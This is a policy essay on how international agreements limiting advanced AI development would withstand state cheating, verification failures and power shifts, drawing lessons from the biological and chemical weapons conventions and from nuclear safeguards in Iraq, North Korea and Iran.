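# How tight and loose international agreements on advanced AI hold up against cheating, failed verification and shifts in power

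## What makes an AI agreement tight or loose, and the three ways it can fail

In an international agreement on advanced AI, states accept limits on how they build or use the most capable AI systems. They might do this to slow a race in which developers neglect safety, or to stop any one country from gaining a lead that the rest could never close. States have long made similar agreements about weapons. Vaynman, in *Enemies in Agreement*, counts about 225 arms control agreements since 1713, making them only somewhat more common than wars between states. No AI agreement with inspection exists yet, so we have to judge how well one would hold up from other technologies and from how companies make AI models.

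### Chips, algorithms and the link between them

A frontier model, meaning one of the most capable of its day, begins with pre-training. Developers run huge amounts of text, images and other data through a neural network and adjust the strengths of its internal connections as it makes mistakes. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by more than 100 independent experts, this takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. In post-training, developers refine the model on narrower examples, or reward good outputs and penalise bad ones. Running the finished model, called inference, also takes computation, and "reasoning" models need more of it because they work through intermediate steps before they answer. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* estimates that OpenAI used about half of its 2025 computing for research and training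 and about half for serving users.

Compute is the usual word for the chips, data centres and electricity behind advanced AI. In *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) explain why regulators turn to it first. Data, algorithms and trained models are files that people can copy and send, while chips are physical objects. A large cluster fills a building and draws a noticeable amount of power, its owner can shut users out, and officials can count its capacity. Very few firms can make the chips. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) note in *How to Catch a GPU* that ASML builds all the extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines and TSMC fabricates almost all advanced logic chips.

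Ownership is nearly as concentrated. Epoch AI's *Hyperscalers control most compute* puts the combined share of Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle at 71% of AI compute at the end of 2025. But the companies that own the chips are not always the ones that use them. OpenAI and Anthropic rented most of their compute when Epoch AI compiled *AI Chip Owners*, and the top labs probably use less than half of the world's AI compute, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*. Inspectors who monitored only those labs would therefore probably miss most of the chips.

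As algorithms improve, limiting chips does less to limit capability. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) separates two effects: developers need less compute to reach a given capability, and they get more capability from a given amount of compute. With the first, smaller actors could build a dangerous model, and a hidden site could be smaller and still produce one. The second lets a state comply with a compute limit and still build what the limit was meant to prevent.

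Scher and Thiergart (2025), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, cite an estimate that algorithms become about three times more efficient each year; the *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives a range of two to six. At the threefold rate, a training run that needs 100,000 chips today would need about 11,000 in two years and under 4,000 in three. Koopmanschap and Barten compare four draft agreements that would ban training runs above limits ranging from 10^24 to 10^27 arithmetic operations. At the same rate, a training run at the lowest limit could match, in a little over six years, what a run at the highest limit achieves today.

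*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) traces most of the past gain in algorithmic efficiency to a couple of big changes in method, with long stretches of small refinements between them. It also finds that gains depend on scale. At 10^16 operations, they may have come to only twentyfold over a decade, against an earlier estimate of 22,000-fold. But 10^16 operations is some ten billion times less than the largest recent training runs, so this finding gives little reason to expect similarly small gains on a covert cluster with tens of thousands of chips. The unevenness may matter more, because a compute limit could work well for years and then fail within months of one discovery.

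Other techniques have a similar effect. In distillation, developers train a small model on the outputs of a stronger one, which lets a laggard catch up cheaply, though not overtake. Baker and colleagues point out in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) that developers can also spread training over many smaller sites, which makes undeclared clusters harder to find. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues deliberately assume that dispersed training works well and that algorithms improve fast, but still think states could verify rules for data centres after a few years of serious effort. Koopmanschap and Barten are more pessimistic, mainly because they consider undeclared sites. In their analysis, detection gets much harder below about 10,000 H100-equivalents (the computing power of 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips, drawing roughly 10 megawatts).

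### Four features of tightness

An agreement can be tight in some respects and loose in others. *The Concept of Legalization* (Abbott, Keohane and colleagues, 2000) found a single scale too crude for international law and used three that can vary independently: how binding the rules are, how precise they are, and how much authority states delegate to third parties. The US–Soviet arms treaties and the Montreal Protocol on ozone, for example, were binding and precise but delegated very little authority.

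For AI, the features that matter are more physical: who controls the compute, who monitors it, who decides on a response when a party breaks the rules, and how hard it is to leave. Three kinds of regime differ on these points. In a loose regime, states keep full control of their AI programmes and accept no binding inspection. In a mutual-inspection regime, each state still runs its own programmes but lets the others check them. In a tight regime, a common body, or devices that no single state controls, can monitor and stop AI work.

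| | Loose | Mutual inspection | Tight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control of compute | Each state and its companies | Each state and its companies, within agreed limits | A common body, or shared locks on the chips |
| Monitoring | Each state's own intelligence | Foreign or joint inspectors, plus intelligence | A common body or built-in devices, continuously |
| Decision on a response | Each state alone | Usually each state, after an agreed procedure | A common body, or a set share of the members |
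| Leaving | A state simply stops | A state gives notice and keeps its chips | A state loses its compute or has to seize it |

Actual designs mix tight and loose features. In *Proving the Negative*, Daley (2026) imagines a US–China deal in which companies keep their chips, a jointly governed secretariat receives tamper-evident records of how they use them, and the parties agree in advance on the consequences of a breach. That deal is fairly tight on monitoring and response but loose on control. A deal could also be tight on control and loose on monitoring, for example if chips had a jointly held off-switch but nobody monitored their everyday use.

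Exit has a legal side and a physical side. Even if a treaty forbids withdrawal, a government with five million chips on its own soil can still leave and use them however it likes. A clause requiring only three months' notice is a stronger barrier if the chips are outside the country.

### Three tests

The obvious danger is defection, in which a party cheats secretly or withdraws openly. The worst case is breakout, a defection that wins a decisive advantage before the others can respond. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) describe the payoffs that advocates of a race assume. If two states both hold back, each gets 3 units of benefit. If both race, each gets 2. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets nothing. Each state then does better by racing, whatever the other does. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reject these payoffs because racing raises the risk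 of catastrophe for the winner too, and winning may not bring domination. They may well be right, but a government that believes the payoffs will still be tempted to defect, so an agreement that is safe only if every government shares their view is fragile.

Verification can fail even when the rules are good. Inspectors may miss cheating or find it late, which can be as bad in practice. The Congressional Research Service's *Monitoring and Verification in Arms Control* (2011) describes the standard the United States has applied to treaties: confidence that it can detect militarily significant violations in time to respond and offset the threat. SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute, concluded from almost 40 years of arms control that no other standard can keep a verification system workable. The time available to respond is the response window, and it may be short for AI because a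 trained model is a file. If inspectors discover a forbidden training run after the developer has finished and copied the model, they have, in Daley's phrase, "information, not a warning".

False alarms are also a failure. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate that 10,000 to 30,000 data centres worldwide draw more than 0.1 megawatts. A screening method that wrongly flagged one in a hundred would put 100 to 300 innocent data centres under suspicion, and each accusation could strain the agreement or give a party a pretext to leave it.

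Finally, inspectors can lose access because a host expels them or narrows what they may see. Even an honest host may do this, because inspection can harm its security. From a training cluster's records, a rival could learn how fast the country can mobilise its compute, where the bottlenecks are and which sites do national security work.

A shift in power can undermine an agreement even if nobody cheats. One party's researchers may find a much more efficient method, or its factories may start to produce chips that it used to import. The bargain that suited it when it was level or behind then no longer does. An agreement holds up against such a shift if the newly strong party still prefers to stay in, or cannot do much harm by leaving.

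### Preventing, deterring and limiting the damage

An agreement can protect its members at three points. The first is prevention, which means that a state that wants to cheat cannot. For example, if chips are in a monitored building and inspectors cannot rule out forbidden work, they can have the power cut. Koopmanschap and Barten regard this fallback as reliable, but it works only on chips the inspectors know about.

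Deterrence leaves a state able to cheat but makes cheating not worth the risk. Iklé (1960), in *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements*, argued that the risk of detection is not enough to deter a violator, who must also fear consequences that outweigh the gain. The strength of deterrence therefore depends on the combination of the odds of being caught, the penalty and the size of the gain. Even an excellent monitoring system may deter nobody without a credible response to violations.

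An agreement limits the damage if the other parties can recover after cheating has happened. Roberts (2001), in *Revisiting Fred Iklé's 1961 Question, "After Detection—What?"*, returns to Iklé's distinction between restoring the military situation that existed before the agreement and punishing the violator beyond that. Restoration is a weak deterrent because a cheater comes out ahead if undetected and is no worse off than before if caught. Iklé described this as "heads you lose, tails we're even". With AI, even restoration is doubtful, because states that paused for two years cannot get that time back and the cheater's model still exists after inspectors find it.

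### One hidden cache under three regimes

Suppose a state owns chips equivalent to five million H100s. Just before it joins an agreement to halt large training runs, it moves 1% of them, or 50,000 H100-equivalents, to sites it never declares. This is plausible because Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that roughly a million advanced chips worldwide are unaccounted for, and they cannot rule out deliberately concealed clusters of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents.

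The state's cache of 50,000 H100-equivalents could support one or two simultaneous training runs on the scale of GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model, based on Epoch AI's estimate that a million could support dozens. But if algorithms improve threefold a year and the covert team keeps up with them, after three years the same chips could do work that would have taken 1.35 million at the start. For comparison, Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's entire stock at the end of 2025 was about 1.7 million.

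Under a loose regime the state has broken a pledge, and the other parties may never learn of it. If their intelligence services do find the sites, each government decides alone what to do. Their main protection is that they still run their own programmes at whatever pace they choose, so a secret 1% may give the cheater very little advantage. The drawback is that nobody could be sure of anyone's restraint even before the cheating began.

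Under mutual inspection, the false declaration is a clear breach, and the hidden chips are far more valuable because the other parties have actually stopped work. Inspectors count the 4.95 million declared chips and find them in order, so exposure depends on sales records that do not add up, an employee who talks, or unusual electricity use. Early exposure gives the other parties time to demand access or restart work elsewhere, but late exposure may not. The cheater can also break out of the agreement by expelling the inspectors and using the declared chips, the other 99% of its stock, to build on what the covert project learned.

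A tight regime makes this cache no easier to find, because tracking chips from the factory only stops new ones from going missing, and these disappeared before the state joined. But it does limit what the state can do next. The state's other 4.95 million chips are in facilities run by a common body, or behind locks it cannot open alone, so it has only 50,000 to use against everyone else's millions. This protection lasts only while the common body and the locks work. If members deadlock over a response, or someone captures the body or breaks the locks, every party loses its protection at once. A component that all parties depend on in this way is a shared failure point, which national programmes do not have, though they are dangerous in other ways. The location of the facilities also matters, because a state can seize those on its own territory.

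### Adoption

Whether an agreement would hold is a separate question from whether states will sign it, and even a robust agreement protects nobody if no state joins. Coe and Vaynman (2020), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, argue that monitoring is the main obstacle to arms control because it must reveal enough to prove compliance without revealing so much that it endangers the inspected state, and often no arrangement does both. Tighter monitoring can therefore make an agreement safer in principle but impossible to reach.

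But good verification can also make states willing to accept deals they would otherwise refuse, as Harack and colleagues point out. They judge agreements to pool AI resources easier to verify today than agreements to regulate national data centres, because a shared institution normally gives its members enough information to see how it uses what they contribute, though pooling requires states to give up more sovereignty. A state that expects a lasting lead may still refuse any of these agreements, and Daley concedes this about the limited one he proposes.

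He recalls the negotiations over a nuclear test ban in early 1963. Seismographs could not always tell an underground explosion from an earthquake, so the United States wanted seven on-site inspections a year, but the Soviet Union offered three. They disagreed on other points too, and the treaty reached later that year left out underground tests, the only category that needed inspectors.

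## Biological and chemical weapons: a ban without inspectors and a ban with them

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 and the Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, each ban a whole class of weapon. The first is a loose regime because its members promised to comply but accepted no inspections. The second is a mutual-inspection regime, in which each state runs its own chemical industry and a permanent body, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), checks it. The Soviet Union cheated on the first treaty and Syria on the second. Few pairs of historical cases are as closely matched, though these two also differ in ways unrelated to inspection.

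### A ban defined by purpose

The biological convention forbids states from developing, making, stockpiling or acquiring germs and toxins in kinds or amounts that no peaceful purpose justifies, along with the means to deliver them. Whether an activity is legal therefore depends almost entirely on its purpose. A laboratory may legally grow anthrax to test a vaccine, and defensive research is also legal.

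Britain proposed the treaty, and the United States ended its own offensive programme in November 1969. According to Leitenberg's *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union*, Moscow opposed the idea for some years before accepting it in 1971. The two superpowers then settled the final text. They removed the British draft's ban on research and its provisions for verification, according to slides from the University of Maryland (2013). A member that suspects another of breaking the treaty can complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union held a veto.

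### Biopreparat

The Soviet Union was preparing to cheat before it signed the treaty. *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia* (Zilinskas, 2016) dates the decision to build a large new programme based on genetic engineering to between 1969 and 1971. In 1974 the government set up Biopreparat, outwardly a civilian pharmaceutical agency, to run much of it. In *Biohazard*, Alibek, who was the agency's first deputy chief from 1988 to 1992, describes more than forty sites in Russia and Kazakhstan. *Bioweapons from Russia*, in Issues in Science and Technology, counts five military facilities and nearly 50 institutes and plants under civilian cover. Biopreparat employed 30,000 to 40,000 people. The programme lasted about twenty years after the treaty was signed, and seventeen after it took effect in 1975.

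The cover was partly true. According to the University of Maryland slides, about 15% of an institute's work was civilian, and managers told staff with mid-level clearance that the rest was defensive. At Vector, a virus institute with 4,200 employees, only 30 had clearance for offensive work. An AI company could hide a forbidden project among permitted ones in much the same way, and few of its employees would know enough to report it.

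The Soviet Union cheated on the ban on biological weapons even though the United States, its main rival, had already given up its own. Zilinskas's explanation begins with Yuri Ovchinnikov, an ambitious biochemist with access to the Politburo. Ovchinnikov wanted money for a science in which the country lagged, and he found that weapons work attracted funding. Many officials also doubted that the Americans had stopped. A Soviet delegation toured the former American weapons laboratories in August 1972, but its leader complained that the visit was superficial. KGB officers continued to tell scientists that the United States had a secret programme.

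American agencies had encouraged this belief with a disinformation campaign in the late 1960s. The Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program* relays the judgement that this was "a horrendous mistake", although according to the Maryland slides, the available Politburo papers do not mention the campaign. Zilinskas thinks the heads of Soviet intelligence knew that the American programme was over, so some of the distrust was probably a pretext. Still, the United States had no accepted way to prove that it had stopped. An AI pause without inspection would have the same weakness, because a government that suspected its rival of secret training would have a reason to start its own.

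### An anthrax leak and two defectors

The West got its best early clue from an accident in April 1979, when maintenance workers at a military plant in Sverdlovsk failed to replace a filter and anthrax spores drifted over part of the city, killing at least 68 people. *U.S. Intelligence on the Deadliest Modern Outbreak* (Wampler and Blanton, 2001) traces how slowly the facts came out. A Russian émigré newspaper in Frankfurt printed the first rumours that October, but CIA analysts initially found the evidence insufficient. After American intelligence rechecked satellite images from the spring and saw roadblocks and decontamination trucks around the plant, the CIA called the circumstantial evidence "compelling". Moscow blamed tainted meat and kept investigators out.

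The CIA had asked Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist, to review the case. In 1989 he told a Senate hearing that the evidence supported the Soviet account. He was finally able to take a team to the city in 1992 and 1993, and they found that nearly all the victims had been in a narrow plume downwind of the plant. In 1994, fifteen years after the leak, he published his conclusion that the Soviet account was wrong. Even this did not prove a breach of the treaty. Meselson estimated that at most a gram had escaped, which was compatible with legal defensive research, while American analysts thought it must have been pounds.

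In the same years the Reagan administration accused Soviet allies of using a toxin known as "yellow rain" in Southeast Asia, a charge investigators later found unsubstantiated. Its accusation about Sverdlovsk was right, but outside scientists had trouble telling which of the two charges was sound. Wampler and Blanton add that the administration's accusations understated the wider Soviet programme.

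In October 1989 Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a leading Biopreparat institute, defected to Britain and revealed a programme about ten times larger than Western services had suspected. *Cracking open the Soviet biological weapons system, 1990* (Hoffman, 2010) published Soviet documents on what followed. The American and British ambassadors protested privately on 14 May 1990. A day later the Politburo member for the arms industry sent Mikhail Gorbachev a selective account of the programme, and in August the foreign minister's talking points for a meeting with his American counterpart still included the line "We have no biological weapons." Western experts made their first visits in January 1991 and left more suspicious than they had arrived. Alibek defected the following year.

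Boris Yeltsin, Russia's first president, told President George H. W. Bush in February 1992 that the American accusations were true, and banned the programme in April. That September his government signed a statement with the United States and Britain in which it admitted the violation and promised access to military sites. Visits to other sites took place, but Russian negotiators then insisted on agreeing every definition and procedure before anyone entered a military site. They also demanded access to American military laboratories abroad. The process had ended by 1996. Twenty years later, Zilinskas found that the military institutes were still closed to outsiders and that Russian officials were again describing the old programme as purely defensive.

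The loose regime therefore failed first at detection, and even proof of cheating brought little enforcement. The Maryland slides attribute the quiet diplomacy partly to American and British reluctance to weaken Gorbachev, and later Yeltsin. A government may hold back in the same way over AI if it prefers the cheating country's leader to the likely successor.

Two decades of Soviet cheating did not produce a breakout. The Soviet forces stockpiled only older, unmodified agents. The engineered strains were ready only around 1990, and the slides describe the means of delivery as weak or lacking. The other powers also had nuclear weapons to deter an attack. The treaty survived a massive violation largely because the Soviet Union gained so little from it. The parties to an AI agreement could not assume that cheating would gain so little. If a covert project produced a model that gave its owner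 a decisive lead, the others might have less than two years to find out.

### Twenty-one measures and no protocol

In 1991 the members of the biological convention asked a group of government experts, known as VEREX, whether scientific methods could provide the verification the treaty lacked. The group met four times in 1992 and 1993 and assessed 21 measures. Some could be carried out from a distance, such as satellite surveillance and monitoring of scientific publications, while others required access to a site, such as interviews, audits, sampling and continuous monitoring by instruments. For each measure, the experts asked whether it could distinguish forbidden from permitted work, how much money it would cost, and how far it would hinder research or expose trade secrets. They concluded that some of the measures would strengthen the treaty, to varying degrees.

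Negotiators then spent 24 sessions between 1995 and 2001 on a binding protocol, under which a new organisation would have regularly visited declared sites and investigated suspicious ones. In March 2001 the chairman circulated a 210-page compromise. The George W. Bush administration rejected both the text and the whole approach in July, arguing that the protocol would not improve compliance and would harm American security and commercial interests. No other inspection system has replaced it. Daley lists disputes over commercial confidentiality, biodefence and export controls among the causes of the failure.

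The American objection had some merit, because an inspector at a declared vaccine plant sees what the plant is doing that day and may learn little about the previous month. But the visits to Soviet and Russian sites are evidence against dismissing inspection altogether. The hosts lied, and the visitors still confirmed their suspicions, though it helped greatly that Pasechnik had already described the programme to their governments. Inspectors and informants are more useful together than separately, so an AI agreement would probably need protected channels for whistleblowers as well as access to data centres.

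The prospect of inspection had also begun to change Soviet behaviour. By November 1986, according to the University of Maryland slides, the Politburo was discussing a timetable for destroying biological stockpiles and the lines that filled the weapons, because it expected the coming chemical treaty to bring foreign inspectors on site. The military won repeated extensions, and advanced research never stopped. The leadership planned to remove the most incriminating equipment but kept the knowledge. This problem would be worse with AI, because a finished model is easy to copy and hide.

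### Declarations, routine visits and challenges

Members of the chemical convention must declare any chemical weapons and weapons factories they have and destroy them under international supervision. They must also declare civilian plants that handle listed chemicals above set amounts. The treaty sorts these chemicals into three schedules, from nerve agents and other substances with few uses except as weapons in the first to chemicals such as phosgene in the third. Phosgene killed soldiers in the First World War, and industry now uses it in bulk to make plastics. OPCW inspectors routinely visit declared sites and compare equipment, stocks and records with the declaration.

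Any member can demand a challenge inspection of an undeclared site, at short notice, anywhere on another member's territory. The host has no right to refuse, though it may cover equipment and negotiate over access to protect unrelated secrets. The OPCW's Executive Council can stop a challenge only if three-quarters of its members vote to do so within 12 hours. On paper, this is about as strong as inspection between sovereign states gets. But the right to challenge deters cheating only if cheats expect somebody to use it, and no member did in the treaty's first 25 years, probably because an accuser risks finding an empty building and inviting a challenge in return.

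The system worked well on what states declared. States finished destroying all declared chemical weapons on 7 July 2023, according to *Statement by the Italian Ambassador HE Augusto Massari at the 30th Session* (Massari, 2025). This took 26 years, and according to the Maryland slides, Russia, which inherited the Soviet stockpile, had destroyed "not one gram" by April 2001.

### Syria after 2013

In August 2013 rockets filled with sarin, a nerve agent, killed an estimated 1,400 people in Ghouta, outside Damascus. Syria joined the chemical convention on 14 September. It did so under American and Russian pressure, to avoid threatened Western airstrikes, according to Arab News' *Undeclared chemical weapons found in Syria* (2026). The chemicals it declared left the country in 2014 for destruction abroad, and inspectors eventually verified the destruction of all 27 declared production facilities,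 according to the OPCW's *Progress in the Elimination of the Syrian Chemical Weapons Programme* (2026). Inspections backed by the threat of force took about a year to eliminate most of what Syria had declared.

But from 2014 onwards inspectors recorded 26 outstanding issues with the declaration, and only seven have been resolved. In December 2024 the OPCW (2024) said that Syria might never have declared some weapons, and that nobody could verify what had happened to others it had declared. Chips could present the second problem too. If a state reported that it had scrapped 20,000 of them, inspectors would need some way to confirm it.

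The attacks continued. Government forces used sarin at Khan Shaykhun in April 2017, and a chlorine attack hit Douma a year later. *New Chemical Weapons Cache Uncovered in Syria* (Flatoff, 2026) recounts that the United States responded with airstrikes both times. The first strikes did not prevent the second attack. A joint UN–OPCW team blamed the Syrian government for Khan Shaykhun in October 2017. Russia, Syria's ally, vetoed the renewal of the team's mandate that October and again in November, and the team had to disband.

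Members of the convention got around the veto in June 2018 by voting to let the OPCW itself identify the perpetrators of chemical attacks, in Syria or elsewhere (OPCW, 2025). In April 2020 its investigators attributed three attacks in March 2017 to the Syrian air force. In July the Executive Council gave Syria 90 days to declare its remaining weapons and the facilities behind those attacks, and to resolve the open issues. Syria did none of this, and in April 2021 the members suspended several of its treaty rights, including its vote.

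The penalty came four years after the attacks and seven years after inspectors began to list the gaps. It weakened the government's standing in The Hague somewhat but removed none of its weapons. If algorithmic efficiency tripled each year, a covert AI team's chips could do 81 times as much useful work after four years. A procedure this slow would be useless against such a project, however good the evidence.

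### What turned up after Assad

Rebels overthrew President Bashar al-Assad in December 2024, and the new government invited the inspectors in. The OPCW had 26 declared locations to consider and information pointing to more than 100 others. By May 2026 its teams had visited over 20. Access was difficult even with the government's cooperation. Seventy-five undeclared cylinders disappeared from a site in the Aleppo area before the OPCW could account for them, and staff left the country in March 2026 as security in the region deteriorated. Israel had also bombed known chemical weapons sites after Assad fell, to keep the contents from radicals. Syria's ambassador to the OPCW told Flatoff's publication that these strikes had made the search harder and that he did not expect a fully accurate declaration would ever be possible.

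In May 2026 the inspectors found dozens of undeclared bombs and rockets, along with chemicals and thousands of pages of documents. The bombs matched the type used at Khan Shaykhun and the rockets the type used in Ghouta, according to Arab News' *What the discovery of Assad-era chemical weapons means for Syria*. In June Syria declared another production facility, a chemical used to make nerve agents, and two storage sites. In August the OPCW verified the destruction of 42 aerial bombs. Al-Monitor's *Syria begins destroying Assad era chemical weapons* (2026) says they were "category three" weapons, which covers unfilled munitions and related equipment, so the operation destroyed no chemical agent. *OPCW commends Syria's cooperation in destroying chemical weapons from ousted regime* (Ibrahim, 2026) reports that in early November a team identified what it believes to be equipment for making or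 using chemical weapons.

The Executive Council restored Syria's rights in July 2026, although 19 of the original issues remained open. The 2021 decision had required Syria to meet every demand first, but members changed the terms in November 2025 so that the Council could take progress into account. This seems sensible, because a new government that inherits a violation needs some reason to reveal it. An AI agreement would need a similar way for a state that confesses to regain its rights.

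The finds also show how limited the earlier detection was. For a decade inspectors knew that the declaration was incomplete, but they could not say where the missing weapons were. They gained access to the sites only because the government changed. The evidence did not settle the argument between governments. At a Security Council meeting in September 2026, transcribed in the United Nations' *The situation in the Middle East* (2026), Russia's representative still doubted that the finds proved the former government's guilt and pointed to armed groups that had held parts of the country.

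### How much the inspectors explain

A simple comparison of the two treaties favours inspection. Scientists argued for fifteen years about what had happened in one Soviet city because there were no inspectors to investigate, whereas the OPCW had a numbered list of problems with Syria's declaration and staff who kept working on them. But the two weapons also differ in how easily outsiders can recognise them. On this point Daley draws on Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, who contrast missile silos, which are large, fixed and easy to recognise, with the fermenters of biotechnology, which can produce beer, vaccines or biological agents. Chemical weapons fall between the two. Their raw materials have civilian uses, but a military arsenal runs to many tonnes of agent, and a sarin plant needs unusual equipment. Some of the chemical treaty's better record is therefore due to chemical weapons being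 easier to recognise than biological ones.

Visibility does not explain everything either. The Soviet programme occupied some fifty sites, and one of its plants, at Stepnogorsk in Kazakhstan, could produce an estimated 300 tons of anthrax spores in 220 days. The buildings were big, but outsiders did not know what went on inside them, which visits can reveal. Syria, a much smaller country, hid finished bombs while inspectors were working there.

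A large AI data centre resembles both. It is easy to find, but a forbidden training run looks much like a permitted one from outside. Verification at declared data centres therefore depends mainly on whether inspectors can check the work itself, as they can sample a chemical tank. The discouraging record in Syria is more relevant to small undeclared clusters.

The cheaters also differed in power. Washington could threaten Syria with airstrikes, and that threat was a major reason Syria joined the treaty. Nobody could have coerced the Soviet Union that way, with or without inspectors. The United States and China, the two states that matter most for an AI agreement, both have nuclear weapons and a veto in the Security Council. If either were caught cheating, other states would have fewer options than they had against Syria, and they would need a penalty they could impose quickly and without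 the Council.

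## Nuclear safeguards in Iraq, North Korea and Iran

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) has inspected nuclear plants since the 1960s. It has a large advantage over the OPCW because plutonium and enriched uranium are rare and radioactive, but it has the same difficulty with enforcement. If its 35-state Board of Governors finds that a country has broken the rules, it can do little more than report the matter to the Security Council, where any permanent member can veto a response.

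Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, states without nuclear weapons promise never to acquire them and let the IAEA check all their nuclear material. The five states that already had the bomb, which are the treaty's strongest members, may keep it and are largely exempt from inspection. An American plan of 1946 to put dangerous nuclear plants under international ownership had failed, so each state runs its own plants and the treaty relies on mutual inspection.

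### Weighing, sealing and sampling

Natural uranium contains about 0.7% uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. Centrifuges raise that share to 3–5% for most power reactors and to about 90% for weapons. Plutonium forms inside reactor fuel, and a chemical plant can separate it. Safeguards track nuclear material because, as Baker (2023) explains in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, obtaining highly enriched uranium or separated plutonium is the hardest step in making a bomb, while design and assembly are relatively simple.

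A state declares what it has and where, and each plant keeps accounts. Inspectors weigh containers, measure radiation, send samples to laboratories and then do a simple sum:

*material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock*

Seals and cameras monitor nuclear material between inspectors' visits. The IAEA plans around a "significant quantity", roughly enough for one bomb, which is 8 kg of plutonium or 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium. It aims to detect the loss of that amount within about a month if the material is nearly ready for a weapon, and within a year if it is low-enriched uranium. These deadlines are meant to give other states time to respond.

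The accounts are only as accurate as the measurements. If a plant separates 8,000 kg of plutonium a year and measures it to within 1%, the accounts alone cannot rule out the loss of 80 kg, enough for ten bombs, so inspectors have to rely on the cameras and seals. A bigger problem is that the accounts include only what a state has declared.

### Iraq before 1991

Iraq belonged to the treaty and accepted inspections. After Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981, Iraq began a secret programme to enrich uranium. Some of the early work took place in undeclared buildings at Tuwaitha, the research centre near Baghdad where IAEA inspectors regularly checked reactor fuel. The inspectors had no routine right to enter the other buildings.

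Iraq also planned to misuse the fuel that inspectors were checking. After it invaded Kuwait in August 1990, it started a crash effort to extract highly enriched uranium from this fuel for a single bomb. Inspectors came about twice a year, so Iraq might have finished the extraction between visits. The Gulf War stopped the work in January 1991.

The secret programme had escaped inspectors for roughly a decade, and they uncovered it only because Iraq lost a war fought for other reasons. The ceasefire terms let them go anywhere and destroy what they found. Iraqi soldiers fired warning shots in June 1991 as inspectors photographed trucks carrying enrichment equipment away from a military base, but over the next few years the inspectors dismantled the programme. These powers were much stronger than any that a state has accepted voluntarily, and they worked well, but they did not make other governments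 believe a negative result. In early 2003 the IAEA reported no evidence that Iraq had revived its nuclear programme, but the United States invaded, partly on the grounds that Iraq had done so. An AI agreement could face the same problem if inspectors found nothing and a powerful member trusted its own suspicions over their findings.

The agency's member states responded to the failure in Iraq with the Additional Protocol, a model agreement approved in 1997. A state that adopts it must also declare uranium mines, centrifuge workshops, research that uses no nuclear material, and every building on a nuclear site. Inspectors can visit such places with 24 hours' notice, or sometimes two hours' notice, and swab surfaces for microscopic traces of uranium. Modified Code 3.1, a separate change to reporting rules, requires a state to report a new plant as soon as it decides to build one. The old rule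 required notice only 180 days before nuclear material arrived.

Baker finds no known major failure where the Additional Protocol has been in force, whereas the earlier system repeatedly missed undeclared plants. This is encouraging, but few states are known to have attempted serious violations under the stronger system, and an undetected one would not appear in the record. The protocol is also voluntary, so the states most likely to cheat can decline it. Allison and Herzog (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation*, note that detection has usually improved in bursts after crises. The protocol came six years after the discoveries in Iraq, and an AI regime that also improved only after a crisis might not have that long.

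### North Korea

North Korea joined the treaty in 1985 but did not admit inspectors under it until 1992. It then declared that it had separated about 90 grams of plutonium, on one occasion in 1990. The inspectors took samples to test this claim. One isotope of plutonium decays into americium at a known rate, so the amount of americium in a sample shows roughly when someone separated the plutonium. The samples indicated several dates. The waste also did not match the plutonium that had supposedly come from it.

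This skilled detective work took only months. American satellite photographs then pointed to two hidden waste sites, and in February 1993 the IAEA demanded access. North Korea refused and gave notice that it would leave the treaty. American intelligence thought it might already have enough plutonium for one or two bombs.

The other states could not agree on a response. China opposed sanctions. The United States considered bombing the reactor at Yongbyon, but North Korean artillery could have shelled Seoul in retaliation. In 1994 the United States and North Korea agreed that North Korea would freeze its plutonium production in exchange for fuel oil and two power reactors less suited to making bombs. Inspectors lived near the site and confirmed the freeze for eight years.

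In 2002 the United States accused North Korea of running a secret uranium programme, and the fuel shipments stopped. North Korea expelled the inspectors that December and left the treaty in January 2003. The treaty requires three months' notice, but North Korea had suspended its 1993 withdrawal one day before it took effect and maintained that it had to give only one more day's notice. It tested a bomb in October 2006.

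Fourteen years passed between the detection of North Korea's violation and the country's first nuclear test. The freeze delayed the programme, but other states failed to stop it in that time. More intrusive inspection would have told them more about the hidden plutonium, but they already knew enough to act. They lacked a response that would make North Korea lose more than it gained from the violation, which Iklé thought deterrence required.

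### The limits and monitoring of the 2015 deal

Iran secretly built enrichment plants at Natanz, which an exile group exposed in 2002, and at Fordow, which Western governments revealed in 2009. It was probably doing what Allison and Herzog, following the political scientist Vipin Narang, call "hedging", which means developing the ability to make a bomb under the cover of a civilian programme while putting off deciding whether to build one.

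The *Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action* (2015) was an agreement between Iran and China, France, Germany, Russia, Britain, the United States and the European Union. For 15 years, Iran could enrich uranium only to 3.67% and keep no more than 300 kg of it. That is about a quarter of the amount that would have to be enriched further to make one weapon, according to the Arms Control Association's *Understanding the JCPOA*. Iran had previously owned nearly 20,000 centrifuges. For ten years it could run only 5,060 old-model centrifuges at Natanz, and another 1,044 stayed at Fordow, where it could not enrich uranium.

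Iran had to cut back its nuclear program before it received sanctions relief. According to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, the IAEA had certified by January 2016 that Iran had eliminated 98% of its uranium stockpile, removed more than 13,000 centrifuges and destroyed the core of a reactor that could have made plutonium.

The negotiators had set these limits by working backwards from breakout time, the time needed to produce enough material for one bomb. The White House's *The Historic Deal that Will Prevent Iran from Acquiring a Nuclear Weapon* estimated that breakout time rose from two or three months to at least 12. Making the material into a usable weapon would have taken more time.

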